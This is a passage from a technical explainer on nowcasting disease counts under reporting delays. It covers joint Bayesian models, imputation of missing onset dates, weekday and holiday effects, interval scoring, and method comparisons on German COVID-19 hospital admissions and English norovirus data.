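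No method was best in every case. Imputation and the offset did well for national influenza-like illness. For dengue, rescaling and exclusion most often gave the best one-week forecasts, though rescaling occasionally produced large errors. In US states, reporting sometimes changed greatly from one season to the next. With one of the two forecasting models, using the uncorrected state data worked better on average than any of the corrections.

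In simulations, outdated shares caused large errors. In one, the first report had included 5% of cases for years and then suddenly included 50%. Dividing by the old 5% made the estimates ten times too high, and the 95% ranges contained the final count only about 10–60% of the time. In another, the share fell from 50% to 5%. Dividing by the old 50% gave estimates that were a tenth of the final count, which was still closer than the raw counts, at a twentieth. Beesley and colleagues conclude that correcting too little may be safer than correcting far too much.

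That conclusion depends partly on how they measured error. If the true count is 100, an estimate of 1,000 is off by 900 and an estimate of 10 is off by 90, though both are wrong by a factor of ten. The underestimate may be no less serious if it leaves a hospital short of beds.

Estimating the shares from the last few weeks of revisions worked much better in both simulations. These estimates adapt when reporting changes but, like the Spanish comparison of two snapshots, they slightly overstate completeness, so the nowcasts tend to be too low.

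For a new disease, there may be no reliable estimates of the shares. In the simulations, excluding the latest weeks gave better forecasts than using the raw counts if the first report included less than about half of the cases, and worse forecasts if it included more. When the shares were known, correcting the latest counts gave better forecasts than excluding them, even if the first report included only 5% of cases. But when the true share was below 10%, even a slightly wrong value made the forecast ranges miss the final count much more often.

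## Models that estimate reporting and incidence together

Dividing a day's count by the share of its reports expected to have arrived uses no data from other days. But the number of people falling ill rarely changes much from one day to the next, so when today has only a few reports, yesterday's figure helps estimate today's.

In the nfidd simulation, the last day had 4 reports when only 2.3% of cases should have arrived, and division gave 175 cases. The nowcast for the day before was 74. Suppose the analyst expects today's incidence, meaning the expected final count for the day, to be the same as yesterday's, give or take 20%. If that expectation follows a gamma distribution and the reports follow a Poisson distribution, the estimate of today's incidence is a weighted average:

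estimate = w × (y / p) + (1 − w) × m

Here y/p is the ordinary nowcast, m is yesterday's nowcast, and the weight is

w = pm / (pm + 25)

The term pm is the number of reports expected by now if nothing has changed since yesterday. The 25 is calculated from the 20% as 1/0.2², and it gives yesterday's figure as much weight as 25 reports.

| | Simulation, last day | Invented outbreak, day 7 |
|---|---|---|
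| Reports so far, y | 4 | 120 |
| Share expected by now, p | 2.3% | 40% |
| Nowcast by division, y/p | 175 | 300 |
| Nowcast for the day before, m | 74 | 239 |
| Weight on today's reports, w | 6% | 79% |
| Weighted estimate | 80 | 287 |
| Final count | 84 | 300 |

In the simulation, fewer than two reports should have arrived, so the estimate relies almost entirely on the day before and falls from 175 to 80. If no cases had been reported yet, the estimate would be 69 instead of zero. On day 7 there are plenty of reports, so the previous day's figure makes little difference.

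The same formula makes the estimate for day 7 13 cases too low, because it assumes no growth and the outbreak was growing. A sudden change would cause a larger error. If the number of people falling ill in the simulation had halved overnight to 37, typically only one report would have arrived by then, and the estimate would have been 72. The drop would have become visible only as more reports for that day came in.

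### Incidence multiplied by delay

Full models apply this idea to every day at once. They start from the same equation as the chain ladder's Poisson model:

expected cases with onset on day t and delay d = λ_t × p(d)

*Gaussian Process Nowcasting* (2021), which corrects weekly counts of COVID-19 deaths in Brazil, describes this product as common among established Bayesian methods. The chain ladder lets each day's incidence λ_t take any value. The newer models link the days, most simply through a random walk:

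log λ_t = log λ_{t−1} + a random step

The steps average zero, and the data determine their typical size. If past incidence has been steady, the model allows only small steps and smooths heavily. This link is called a smooth prior because it describes what the analyst considers plausible before seeing the latest counts.

The software usually fits the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws thousands of combinations of incidence and delays that are consistent with the data and the priors. For each combination, it keeps the reported cells of the triangle, simulates the empty ones and adds up the rows. The spread of the totals reflects chance, error in the curve and uncertainty about incidence, so none of these needs a separate formula.

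A joint fit also uses the row totals to estimate delays. As with day 7's row in the chain ladder, an unusually low first report could mean few cases or slow reporting. Stoner and Economou point out that older methods ignored this ambiguity by correcting for delays first and modelling incidence afterwards. In a joint model, the smooth prior makes a sudden drop in incidence unlikely, so if the model allows delays to vary, it can attribute part of a low count to slow reporting.

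McGough and colleagues introduced NobBS (Nowcasting by Bayesian Smoothing), one of the simplest models of this kind, in 2020. Incidence follows a random walk, a single set of delay probabilities applies throughout a moving window of recent dates, and the counts follow a negative binomial distribution. The user chooses only the horizon and the window length.

### Germany's *E. coli* outbreak

In 2011, contaminated sprouts caused one of the largest recorded outbreaks of a dangerous strain of *E. coli*. In Germany, 855 people developed haemolytic-uraemic syndrome, a severe complication, and the national public health institute nowcast their hospital admissions daily. Höhle and an der Heiden later used the outbreak to compare several nowcasting methods, including a joint model.

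They expected incidence to rise, level off and fall, so they modelled its logarithm as a quadratic spline, a curve made of quadratic pieces joined at regular intervals. They put no joins in the most recent week, where the curve could otherwise veer in the wrong direction. They estimated a separate probability for each reporting delay and let these probabilities change once, on 23 May, when officials asked health authorities to pass on suspected cases without the usual quality checks.

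The test covered the 33 days from 2 June to 4 July, with ten nowcasts on each day. It left out the three most recent dates each time because results for them were too random to be worth publishing. The score below penalises a nowcast for assigning probability to values far from the final count, so lower is better.

| Method | Average score | Final counts outside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lawless's method | 15.23 | 16% |
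| Bayesian, truncation ignored | 1.79 | 7% |
| Bayesian, corrected for truncation | 1.77 | 5% |
| Joint model | 1.39 | 9% |

Lawless's method did badly partly because it gave zero cases with no uncertainty whenever no reports had arrived, and because its normal approximation suits large counts better than small ones. The joint model had the best score, although its ranges were somewhat too narrow. It also did better than the other Bayesian methods when Höhle and an der Heiden simulated reports with constant delays, so some of its advantage came from the smooth curve and not just from the change on 23 May.

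Early in the outbreak, however, the joint model was no better than the simpler ones, even though only it allowed for the faster reporting. With so little data, its flexible delays and quadratic curve together projected the early trend too far. The joint model worked very well after the peak, when an agency needs it least. Höhle and an der Heiden add that in a real outbreak, robustness often matters more than the best fit.

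### Expecting the same level or the same trend

A smooth prior matters most on the newest days, when there is little other information. In the invented outbreak, cases rose from 240 on day 6 to 300 on day 7. Before any reports for day 8 arrive, a random walk predicts about 300 cases that day, while a model that continues the trend predicts another 25% rise, to 375.

Lison and colleagues tested the difference on 50 simulated epidemics with an average reporting delay of nine days. One model used a random walk. The other used a renewal equation, which calculates new infections from recent ones:

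expected infections today = R × (infections on recent days, weighted by how likely each is to cause a new infection now)

If the reproduction number, R, stays the same, cases continue to grow or shrink at about the current rate. The random walk model's nowcasts were too low during growth and too high during decline. The renewal model was more accurate in both phases, but its nowcasts were too high at the peak because the newest data contained little evidence that transmission had changed. Two weeks later, when most reports had arrived, the two models gave similar estimates.

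Replacing the random walk with a prior that continues recent trends removed most of the bias. Lison and colleagues conclude that when delays are long, a nowcast for the latest days can amount to a forecast based on little data.

One way to smooth is to fit a single surface over the whole reporting triangle, so that counts are similar for neighbouring days and neighbouring delays. For the 2013–14 measles outbreak in the Netherlands, a model of this kind that assumed a constant level gave nowcasts that were too low in June, when cases were rising, and at the July peak. A version that continued the trend gave nowcasts that were too high in June but about right at the peak. Both versions' nowcasts were slightly too high in August, when cases were falling.

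The Dutch model needed prior information about delays too. The first patient fell ill on 8 May but did not appear in the database until 27 May, so in its early weeks the outbreak's own records gave almost no information about delays. The model therefore used older measles reports, in which the delay averaged 12 days and 99% of cases were reported within six weeks. Without such constraints, it was almost impossible to extend the surface reliably into the empty part of the triangle. Fitting the constrained model took seconds.

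Some reporting systems have no records of delays. *Quantifying, Understanding, and Correcting for Delays in Routine Dengue Case Reporting* found that reporting delays differed markedly between countries in the Americas. It suggests using the factors that predict delays across places and times to build strong priors for countries without such records. An analyst would then rely on priors for both the delays and the latest incidence.

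### Delays that vary by date

Weekday patterns in reporting are difficult for a model with one delay curve. If an office processes few reports on Sundays, the drop appears at a different delay for each onset date: zero days for patients whose symptoms began on Sunday, one day for Saturday and two for Friday. These cells lie on a diagonal of the reporting triangle.

epinowcast's *Model definition and implementation* handles this through the ordinary hazard, the chance that a case arrives on a given day if it hasn't arrived before. With delay probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the hazards are 40%, 50%, 67% and 100%. A joint model can use them because it also estimates how many cases are still missing.

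The model then adds effects to the log-odds of each hazard. Suppose the odds of a report are half as high as usual on Sundays. For patients who fell ill that Sunday, the chance of being reported that day falls from 40% to 25%. For those who fell ill on Saturday and are still unreported, it falls from 50% to 33%, and for those from Friday, from 67% to 50%. A single number therefore describes the Sunday slowdown for all onset dates. Effects can also depend on the onset date, as when patients who fall ill during a holiday wait longer to see a doctor.

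By default, epinowcast uses a random walk for incidence and a log-normal distribution for delays, which needs only two parameters. Users can replace the random walk with a renewal equation, which the package documentation recommends when data are sparse. They can also fit several regions or age groups together, so that the estimates for a group with few cases also use data from the others.

### Modelling the cumulative share itself

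Hazards become hard to interpret at long delays. Few people have a clear idea of the share of cases that should arrive in week six out of those still missing after week five. Stoner and Economou therefore prefer to model the expected consolidation function directly:

probit(S_{t,d}) = ψ_d + β_t

S_{t,d} is the share of day t's cases expected to be reported within delay d. The probit converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The ψ_d set the usual share for each delay, and β_t moves all of day t's shares up or down as reporting speeds up or slows down. If the usual shares are 40%, 70% and 90%, a β_t of 0.3 raises them to 52%, 80% and 94%, and a β_t of −0.3 lowers them to 29%, 59% and 84%.

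They chose this form after plotting the curves for dengue in Rio de Janeiro, which had similar shapes at different heights. The actual shares vary around the expected ones according to a generalized Dirichlet distribution, which extends the beta distribution described earlier to several delays. The final counts have their own negative binomial model, with one spline for the season and another for longer trends.

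Stoner and Economou tested the model as if it were early March 2013, using weekly data and a horizon of about six months. Less than 20% of the newest week's cases had been reported. The 95% range for that week's final count was wide, about 1,300 to 3,700, but it was enough to show that a large outbreak was under way. A model that treated each cell of the triangle as independent gave nearly the same central estimates but much wider ranges, because it predicted the cells separately and then added up their errors.

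Without the extra variation in the shares, ranges meant to include 95% of the reported proportions included fewer than 70%. In a longer test covering the whole 2013 outbreak, the model's 80% and 95% ranges for the final counts were reliable, but its 50% and 65% ranges were less consistent.

### A comparison on English hospital deaths

*A Powerful Modelling Framework for Nowcasting and Forecasting COVID-19 and Other Diseases* (2019, updated during the pandemic) compares this approach with its main competitors. The data are daily COVID-19 deaths in English hospitals, by date of death. Each model estimated the current day's total in seven regions for 20 days from 15 April 2020. The figures below are averages per region.

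| Model | Root mean squared error | Average overestimate | Width of 95% range | Final counts inside the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Dirichlet-multinomial | 13 | 2 | 48 | 96% |
| Same trends, independent cells | 12 | 3 | 58 | 99% |
| Extended chain ladder with a random walk | 17 | 10 | 79 | 99% |
| NobBS | 19 | 13 | 83 | 98% |
| NobBS, 14-day window | 18 | 10 | 70 | 97% |

The top two rows use the same incidence splines and delay curves and are about equally accurate, so the generalized Dirichlet part narrowed the ranges without improving the central estimates. The larger improvement came from the splines and the weekly reporting cycle, which NobBS does not include.

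All three models with a random walk overestimated deaths. Deaths were falling throughout the test, so a model that assumes yesterday's level will continue will usually be too high, which the paper gives as the likely explanation. The test covered only twenty days of decline, so it doesn't show how the splines would have performed in March, when deaths were rising fast, or at the peak, where models that continue a trend tend to do worst. Another limitation is that the developers of the winning method ran the comparison.

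Treating regions separately can also make the range for the national total too narrow, because when deaths rise or fall in several regions at once, the errors in their nowcasts tend to go the same way. The full version of the model therefore gives each region its own curve but pulls all the curves towards a shared one for England.

Like the reverse-time hazard, these models cannot represent a count that staff revise downwards, because they do not allow a negative number of cases in any cell.

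### Filling in missing onset dates

All of these methods need an onset date for each case. Dropping undated cases makes the nowcast too low, and it distorts the trend if the proportion of undated cases changes. The usual solution is to impute a plausible onset date for each undated case, based on the cases that have one.

The imputed delay has to come from cases reported at about the same time. On day 7 of the invented outbreak, 250 cases entered the database, and 48% of them had fallen ill that day. If half of the 250 had no onset date, 60 of the 125 dated cases would have onset on day 7, and giving the undated cases the same proportions would restore the correct count of 120. If the analyst used the consolidation function instead, only 40% of the undated cases, or 50, would go to day 7. The count would be 110, and dividing by 40% would give a nowcast of 275 instead of 300. Grouping cases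 by report date biases estimates of the consolidation function, as explained earlier, but it gives the right proportions for imputing missing onset dates.

De Salazar and colleagues used the correct version for Madrid and Murcia in spring 2020. They estimated delays from cases reported over the previous three days, or over a longer period if there were too few cases, and allowed for slower reporting at weekends. They drew 100 sets of onset dates for the cases that lacked them, ran NobBS on each set and combined the results. The nowcasts made with data up to 9 April were closer than the uncorrected counts to the curve estimated a week later.

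The method assumes that undated cases have the same delays as dated ones reported at the same time. To test this, De Salazar and colleagues hid some of the known dates. When they hid dates mainly from cases with short delays, or mainly from cases with long ones, the reconstructed curve was skewed. They also found that nowcasts could be biased when many dates were missing and case numbers changed suddenly near the end of the data.

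Onset dates are often recorded after the case itself. In Madrid, 37% of 50,745 cases had no onset date on 9 April, but only 16% of 56,057 had none a week later. The number of undated cases fell from about 19,000 to 9,000 while the total grew, so staff must have been adding dates to old records. A case may have lacked a date on 9 April only because the interview had not happened yet.

Lison and colleagues avoid the separate imputation step. If α_t is the probability that a case with onset on day t has a recorded date, the expected number of dated cases in each cell is

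λ_t × p(d) × α_t

Undated cases have a known report date, so the model predicts their total for each report date by multiplying each cell on the diagonal by 1 − α_t and adding the results. In the example, with α at one half, incidence of 300, 240, 200 and 180 on the last four days gives 125 undated reports on day 7. The undated cases thus help estimate incidence even though the model never assigns them a date.

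In simulations where 20–60% of dates were missing, the joint model and two kinds of imputation gave similar nowcasts for the latest week, but differences appeared after a week or two. Imputation that ignored the report date made the peak too low. Imputation based on the report date was unbiased, but its uncertainty ranges were too narrow because Lison and colleagues could run it only once instead of drawing many sets of dates, as the Spanish study had. The joint model had wider ranges and better scores.

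They also applied the joint model to 25,831 COVID-19 hospital patients in Switzerland, a third of whom had no onset date. It scored better than a random-walk model with imputed onset dates in every phase except the peaks. The true onset counts were unknown, however, so the benchmark was an average of the models' later estimates. Both models' estimates were too low at the start of the epidemic, probably because the data from the first few patients were misleading about the delays. The joint model needs a different prior for α_t when staff add onset dates later, as in Madrid, because the most recent reports will then have the most missing onset dates.

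### Neural networks

Machine learning can replace the equations for incidence, delays or both. *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025) builds it into the EM algorithm, the repeated correction that Harris used for AIDS. The aim is to use past data and details of individual events to learn how events occur and how they are reported. A flexible method could find patterns an analyst would not think to specify, such as an interaction between a patient's age and the region's reporting speed.

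*Improving Epidemic Analyses with Privacy-Preserving Integration of Sensitive Data* (2025) trains a neural network called DPEPINN to predict final counts directly from sequences of provisional ones. On data from Bogotá, its nowcasts were closer to the final counts than those of an LSTM, a standard neural network for sequences, most clearly for the most recent dates. It worked best when it used sensitive data without privacy protection, so an agency that has to add random noise to protect individuals would lose some of the benefit. Its advantage over an LSTM is also little evidence that a neural network would beat NobBS or a spline model, which can work with much less data.

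### One model for many surveillance systems

Most of these tests involve a single disease and a model designed for it. In *A roadmap to account for reporting delays for public health situational awareness*, Lopez, Bastos and colleagues tested how NobBS performs when an agency runs it automatically on many systems. They used weekly COVID-19 data from six US states and dengue data from Puerto Rico, reconstructed the data available on 321 past dates, and scored the nowcasts for the latest three weeks.

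A nowcast counted as failed if it gave the final counts an average probability below 1 in 10,000. Depending on the settings, 19–31% failed. The best results came from a horizon that covered 95% of recently observed delays and a training window only one week longer than the horizon. The package's default, which uses the whole history, gave the lowest scores. This definition of failure is somewhat strict for large outbreaks, where even a good nowcast spreads its probability over thousands of possible counts.

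Florida accounted for many of the failures. Almost all of its COVID-19 cases from late 2020 had delays of at least 15 weeks, apparently because the state submitted old cases in large batches. In the typical nowcast, more than 12,000 cases from the latest three weeks had not yet arrived, and 99% of the state's nowcasts failed. Lopez and colleagues advise against nowcasting when officials expect to report in batches.

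The ranges were too narrow elsewhere as well. With the best settings, the 95% ranges contained the final count 84% of the time. That figure excludes every date on which any of the tested settings failed, which removed 44% of all nowcasts. Doubling the horizon raised coverage to 90% but slightly worsened the scores.

On data from Idaho and Michigan, with no failures removed, NobBS had better overall scores than two more elaborate models, epinowcast and nowcaster (a package based on the extended chain ladder). But none of the three packages' 95% ranges contained the eventual count more than 68% of the time. epinowcast could produce only daily estimates at the time, which Lopez and colleagues added up into weeks, so the test did not use one of epinowcast's main strengths, its ability to model weekday patterns.

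Computing time ranges from seconds to hours. The median time per nowcast was 2 seconds for NobBS and 19 seconds for nowcaster, which uses an approximation instead of MCMC. However, at least one estimate had not converged by the usual standard in 35% of NobBS runs, compared with 9% of epinowcast runs. Stoner and Economou's dengue model took about 30 minutes, and the English hospital model took 10 to 20 minutes. A version for severe respiratory illness in Brazil, with more regions and a longer history, took about 12 hours, which is too slow for daily updates.

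An agency with many nowcasts also needs a way to spot the bad ones before it publishes them. Lopez and colleagues found that failures were most likely when the 95% range was wide compared with recent counts and the epidemic curve had been erratic over the previous 12 weeks. Using these two signs and the number of recent cases, they identified 84% of failures in held-out test data and wrongly flagged 4% of the other nowcasts. The test did not include Florida. As a cautious rule, they consider a nowcast likely to be stable if its 95% range is less than ten times the average weekly count for the latest three weeks.

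Researchers disagree about how well a general nowcasting tool can work across surveillance systems. Lopez and colleagues cite a study of the 2022 mpox outbreak in England as arguing that each system needs its own model. They argue instead for a flexible approach with automatic settings that can serve many jurisdictions of different sizes, but they also want analysts to work closely with the people who collect the data. An analyst relying on automatic settings alone would not have known that Florida was about to submit 15 weeks of old cases at once.

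## What happens when reporting speeds up or slows down

All nowcasts carry past reporting behaviour forward in some form, so they go wrong when that behaviour changes. Suppose N people fell ill on some day and the database already holds a share π′ of them. The count is then π′ × N. An analyst who thinks the share is π divides by π and gets

nowcast = N × π′/π

The nowcast is off by a factor of π′/π, whatever the size of the outbreak. If only 90 of day 7's 300 cases in the invented outbreak had been reported the same day, instead of 120, the true share would have been 30%. Dividing 90 by the assumed share of 0.4 gives a nowcast of 225, three-quarters of the true count. Because the nowcast for day 6 is 239, cases would wrongly appear to have peaked, which is the mistake nowcasting is meant to prevent.

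A lasting slowdown also creates a false trend, because the error is largest for the newest days. Suppose the usual shares of 40%, 70% and 90% fall to 30%, 60% and 85%. The nowcast is then 25% too low for today, 14% too low for yesterday and 6% too low for the day before. If 300 people were falling ill every day, the nowcasts for those days would be 225, 257 and 283, so the outbreak would seem to be shrinking. Faster reporting has the opposite effect and makes a steady outbreak seem to grow.

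A gradual change in reporting speed can also bias the nowcast. If same-day completeness has been falling by one percentage point a week, and the analyst's curve comes from data that are six weeks old on average, the curve might give 40% when the true share is 34%. The nowcast would then be 15% too low, and it would remain too low for as long as the decline continued.

### Slower reports or fewer patients

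On day 7, the analyst sees only the 90 reports, which could mean 225 cases if the usual 40% have been reported, or 300 if only 30% have. The analyst can't tell which from the first count alone.

Later snapshots of the database answer this question. The table shows how many of day 7's cases the database would contain in three situations, each starting with 90 cases.

| | Day 7 | Day 8 | Day 9 | Day 10 |
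|---|---|---|---|---|
| 225 cases, usual speed | 90 | 158 | 203 | 225 |
| 300 cases, office catches up the next day | 90 | 210 | 270 | 300 |
| 300 cases, lasting slowdown | 90 | 180 | 255 | 300 |

Each day, dividing the latest count by the usual share for its delay gives a new nowcast for day 7. In the first row it stays at 225. In the second it jumps to 300 on day 8 and stays there, and in the third it climbs through 257 and 283 to 300. An analyst who keeps old nowcasts can look for a slowdown by checking whether the estimates for the same onset day keep rising. One day's evidence may not be enough, because the first and third rows differ by only 22 cases on day 8, and chance alone moves the number of new reports by about 8 either way.

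Reports that arrive on day 7 about earlier patients can sometimes help distinguish a reporting delay from a fall in cases. The nowcast made on day 6 predicted that about 71 more reports about that day's patients would arrive by day 7. If an office worked slowly on day 7 and processed a quarter fewer reports than usual, only about 54 would arrive, and there would be a similar shortfall for patients from days 4 and 5. If fewer people had fallen ill on day 7, reports about earlier patients would arrive as usual. They would also arrive as usual if day 7's patients were slower to see a doctor, so the analyst would have to wait to tell these last two cases apart.

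### Weekends, holidays and backlogs

Analysts can adjust for weekends and holidays, but unexpected disruptions are harder to deal with, according to CDC's *Practical Modeling Concepts for Public Health Video 4* (2026).

Weekend reporting delays are manageable because they recur. Suppose a system receives 44% of case reports on the same day from Monday to Saturday but only 16% on Sunday. An analyst who divides every same-day count by the average, 40%, will be 10% too high on six days and 60% too low on Sunday. These errors cancel out over several weeks of same-day nowcasts, but anyone relying on Sunday's nowcast alone will still underestimate cases.

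*Collaborative nowcasting of COVID-19 hospitalization incidences in Germany* (Wolffram, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) compared eight nowcasting methods in the winter of 2021–22. Estimates from one method that did not adjust for the day of the week tended to be too low on Mondays and were often too high on Fridays or Saturdays.

A separate curve for each weekday doesn't account for holidays, because it treats Easter Monday as an ordinary Monday. After the Easter weekend of 2022, first reports in Germany were much less complete than usual, and the combined nowcast of Tuesday 19 April was considerably too low. The next day, one model gave an implausibly wide range for the state of Lower Saxony, probably because the rapid changes in delay caused numerical problems. That range badly distorted the mean of the eight nowcasts but not their median.

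Unscheduled disruptions to reporting can make a nowcast too low or too high. In mid-November 2021, hospitals in Saxony were overwhelmed and reporting suffered, so most of the models gave nowcasts that were too low. Wolffram and colleagues knew about the problem and put a warning on their website. In Bremen, officials deleted some hospital admissions from the record on 12 and 13 January 2022, presumably because the entries were mistaken. The nowcasts up to 11 January had scaled up those entries along with the rest, so they were considerably too high.

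A backlog can also distort nowcasts after it clears, because the slow days stay in the data used to estimate the curve. If the analyst averages four days, three with a same-day share of 40% and one with 30%, the estimate is 37.5%. Once the office is back to normal, 120 same-day reports give a nowcast of 320 instead of 300.

Nowcasters usually handle changing delays by using only recent data. Tariq and colleagues studied weekly data from the Ebola epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018, where delays changed as conflict escalated and as staff corrected old records. They assume delays are stable only within a short window, such as the last 6 to 8 weeks, and compare windows of 3 to 11 weeks. To choose a window, they plot how the ratio of cases reported in the week of onset to cases reported a week later changes over time. The plot is always at least a week behind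 because the second count takes a week to arrive.

### A changing mix of patients

Overall reporting speed can change even if every clinic and laboratory works as before. Suppose 60% of children's cases and 30% of adults' cases are reported the same day. If a third of the patients are children, 40% of all cases are reported the same day. If a school outbreak raises the proportion of children to half, that share rises to 45%, and an analyst who still divides by 40% gets a nowcast that is 12.5% too high.

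Reporting delays often differ between age groups and regions. Johnson and colleagues found that the mean delay for German hospital admissions ranged from 3.7 days for children under five to 5.9 days for people aged 35 to 59. Differences between states were larger. In Bremen, the first published figure included more than 75% of the eventual admissions, while in Saxony and Hamburg it included less than half.

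The differences between states mattered for policy. From November 2021, Germany tied its COVID-19 restrictions to hospital admissions per 100,000 people, with thresholds of 3, 6 and 9, and applied them to the first published figure without correction. A first figure of 6 meant a final figure of less than 8 in Bremen and more than 12 in Saxony. Wolffram and colleagues accept that a legal rule needs a simple, unambiguous number but argue that nowcasts give a fuller picture for every other purpose.

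Adjusting for the mix requires a separate curve for each group, each estimated from fewer cases. Another approach is to rely less on the early reports. A team at the Technical University of Ilmenau predicted admissions from the number of positive tests, using the proportion of people admitted within a given number of days of their test. Slow hospital reporting affected this model much less, but it relied on these proportions staying constant. When the milder Omicron variant replaced Delta in January 2022, a smaller share of infected people needed hospital care, and the model's nowcasts were too high for a while.

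### Scoring a nowcast and its range

Studies often compare methods by the weighted interval score, mentioned earlier, for which lower is better. It starts by scoring each range separately. For a range from l to u, the score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the final count falls outside the range)

where α is the probability the range leaves out, such as 0.05 for a 95% range. The first term penalises width and the second penalises a miss. A miss costs 40 points per case for a 95% range but only 4 for a 50% range, because a method that claims near-certainty should rarely be wrong.

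The full score combines K ranges with the error of the median, m. If y is the final count,

weighted interval score = (|y − m| + the sum of α × each range's score) / (2K + 1)

The German comparison used ranges of 50%, 80% and 95%, so K was 3.

For the 90 same-day reports on day 7, the nowcast is 225. If the analyst treats the 40% share as exact, the three ranges are about 212–238, 201–249 and 189–261. Suppose the final count is 300. The 95% range is 72 cases wide and its upper end is 39 below the final count, so its score is 72 + 40 × 39 = 1,632, which is multiplied by 0.05 to give 81.6. Adding the weighted scores for the other two ranges and the median's error of 75, then dividing by 7, gives an overall score of 58. The table compares this with two alternatives.

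| | Score if the final count is 225 | Score if the final count is 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowcast of 225 | 3.7 | 58 |
| Nowcast of 225, ranges twice as wide | 7.5 | 41 |
| Uncorrected count of 90, no range | 135 | 210 |

Doubling the width of the range worsens the score by about 4 points if reporting was normal and improves it by 17 if reporting had slowed. A method with mediocre central estimates can therefore score well if its ranges accurately reflect its uncertainty. Even the nowcast that used the wrong share scores far better than the uncorrected count. For an estimate with no range, the score is the absolute error.

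Because scores are measured in cases, they tend to be higher for larger groups. In the German data, the simple chain ladder method scored about 4 for children under five and 46 for people aged 60 to 79, who had the most admissions. Researchers therefore usually divide a method's score by that of a reference method. A relative score of 0.93 means 7% less error than the reference method.

### Eight methods in real time

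Most tests of nowcasting methods use old data, which lets researchers choose settings with hindsight. Wolffram and colleagues registered their plan in advance and collected nowcasts every day from 22 November 2021 to 29 April 2022. Six academic groups took part, along with Germany's national public health institute and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*. Each day, every team estimated the final figure for that day and the 28 days before it.

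Germany's seven-day hospitalization count was difficult to nowcast because it covered people who tested positive during the seven days and later went to hospital, dated by when their test was registered. As *Post-processing and weighted combination of infectious disease nowcasts* explains, this adds the time between test and admission to the ordinary reporting delay. The first published figure included 50–60% of eventual admissions, a share that rose slightly over the winter. After 14 days, around 85% were included, and more than 3% were still missing after 70 days.

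All the methods improved greatly on the uncorrected figures. Most reduced the error by about 80%, and the Ilmenau model reduced it by about 90% at the national level. But most nowcasts were somewhat too low, and nearly all the uncertainty ranges were too narrow.

Much of the downward bias arose because most teams ignored delays of more than about 40 days, which made every nowcast too low by the same proportion. The uncertainty range for the current day was usually wide enough to include the final figure anyway, but the ranges for dates two weeks back were narrow and often missed it.

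The Ilmenau team allowed for delays of up to 84 days. When the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology reran its own method with 80 days instead of 40, its scores improved, and for age groups they came close to the Ilmenau model's. Wolffram and colleagues also rescored the nowcasts against admissions reported within 40 days, the target that most teams had in effect been predicting. The Ilmenau model, with its horizon shortened to match, scored about the same as the others, so much of its lead came from the choice of horizon. It also tended to predict slightly too many admissions within any given horizon, which partly made up for the later ones it ignored.

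The Ilmenau and Karlsruhe methods had the most reliable uncertainty ranges, and both based them on the errors of past nowcasts instead of a model's own assumptions. The Karlsruhe method's central estimates were worse than average, and it scored well mainly because its ranges were wide. A Munich team later switched to ranges based on past errors and improved its scores, but its ranges were still too narrow.

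The plain average of all the teams' estimates was the best nowcast for the most recent eight days, which matter most to a health agency. Averaging helps when methods make different mistakes, but it couldn't remove the downward bias on older dates because most of the teams had chosen the same horizon.

### The simple method on the same data

The Karlsruhe method is a version of the chain ladder, and baselinenowcast was developed from it. The coding error mentioned earlier was in this method's code, so the 2023 comparison probably understated its performance.

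Johnson and colleagues tested the package on the same winter's admissions, this time judging each nowcast by the count 40 days later. The 50% ranges contained that count 55% of the time and the 95% ranges 96% of the time, so they were slightly too wide. That is much better than most teams did in the original study, but the target was also easier because it excluded the very long delays that had made those teams' nowcasts less accurate.

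The next table shows how the score changed when they altered one setting at a time. The standard version scores 1.

| Change to the standard version | All age groups | Ages 0–4 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate curve for each weekday | 0.93 | 1.09 |
| Twice as much past data | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Half as much past data | 1.08 | 1.16 |
| Complete rows only | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| National curve and spread for every age group | 1.14 | 2.28 |

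The national curve reduced accuracy the most, and the π′/π factor explains the direction of the error. Young children's admissions reached the database faster than average, so the national curve understated how complete their counts were and the nowcasts were too high. For people aged 60 to 79, the national curve made almost no difference (0.99), presumably because they made up so much of the national data. Johnson and colleagues still expect a shared curve to help when a group has very few cases or its delays are fluctuating rapidly. In early February, soon after delays had fluctuated rapidly among children aged 5 to 14, the shared curve did slightly better than separate curves.

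Using a separate curve for each weekday improved the nowcasts most for the oldest patients, reducing error by 11% for those over 80, but made them worse for both groups of children under 15. Splitting a small number of admissions by weekday leaves very few for each curve.

Leaving out the incomplete rows raised the error by 4% overall, less than one might expect given that those rows hold the newest evidence about delays. Using only complete rows lowered the error in late December and in February, when Johnson and colleagues think delays were stable, and raised it during the rest of the winter. The effect also varied by age, from 10% less error among the youngest to 24% more at ages 35 to 59.

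The amount of past data also affected the ranges. The 95% ranges contained 90% of the final counts with half the data and 98% with twice the data.

### Norovirus in England

English norovirus results arrive much faster than the German admissions data. Mellor, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *An application of nowcasting methods*, nowcast laboratory-confirmed cases every Sunday from November 2023 to March 2024, covering the previous seven days each time. They compared several methods:

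- Copying the previous week's counts, with no range.
- A time-series forecast that ignored the incomplete week altogether.
- epinowcast, the Bayesian package described earlier.
- A generalized additive model, a type of regression that adds smooth curves together. This one had a curve for the date of the sample and another for the delay, plus effects for the weekday of the sample and of the report.

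The average daily scores were 7.7 for copying the previous week, 4.6 for the forecast, 3.0 for epinowcast and 2.3 for the additive model. Most of the forecast's advantage over copying came from giving a range, since its central estimates were off by 7.2 cases on average, compared with 7.7 for copying. The additive model's were off by 3.4, so the incomplete counts were well worth using. Adding data on symptoms people had entered into the health service's online advice tool made the forecast much worse, raising its score to 10.3.

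Johnson and colleagues then ran their simple method on the same weeks. Copying the previous week scored 2.29 times as high as the simple method, while epinowcast scored 11% lower and the additive model 35% lower (lower is better). For Monday to Thursday, when most results were already in, the simple method matched the additive model and beat epinowcast. It did worse at the weekend, particularly on Sunday, when its ranges were much wider than the additive model's. Giving each weekday its own curve made the simple method worse because it then needed older data. The additive model can estimate weekday effects from the same recent weeks it uses for everything else.

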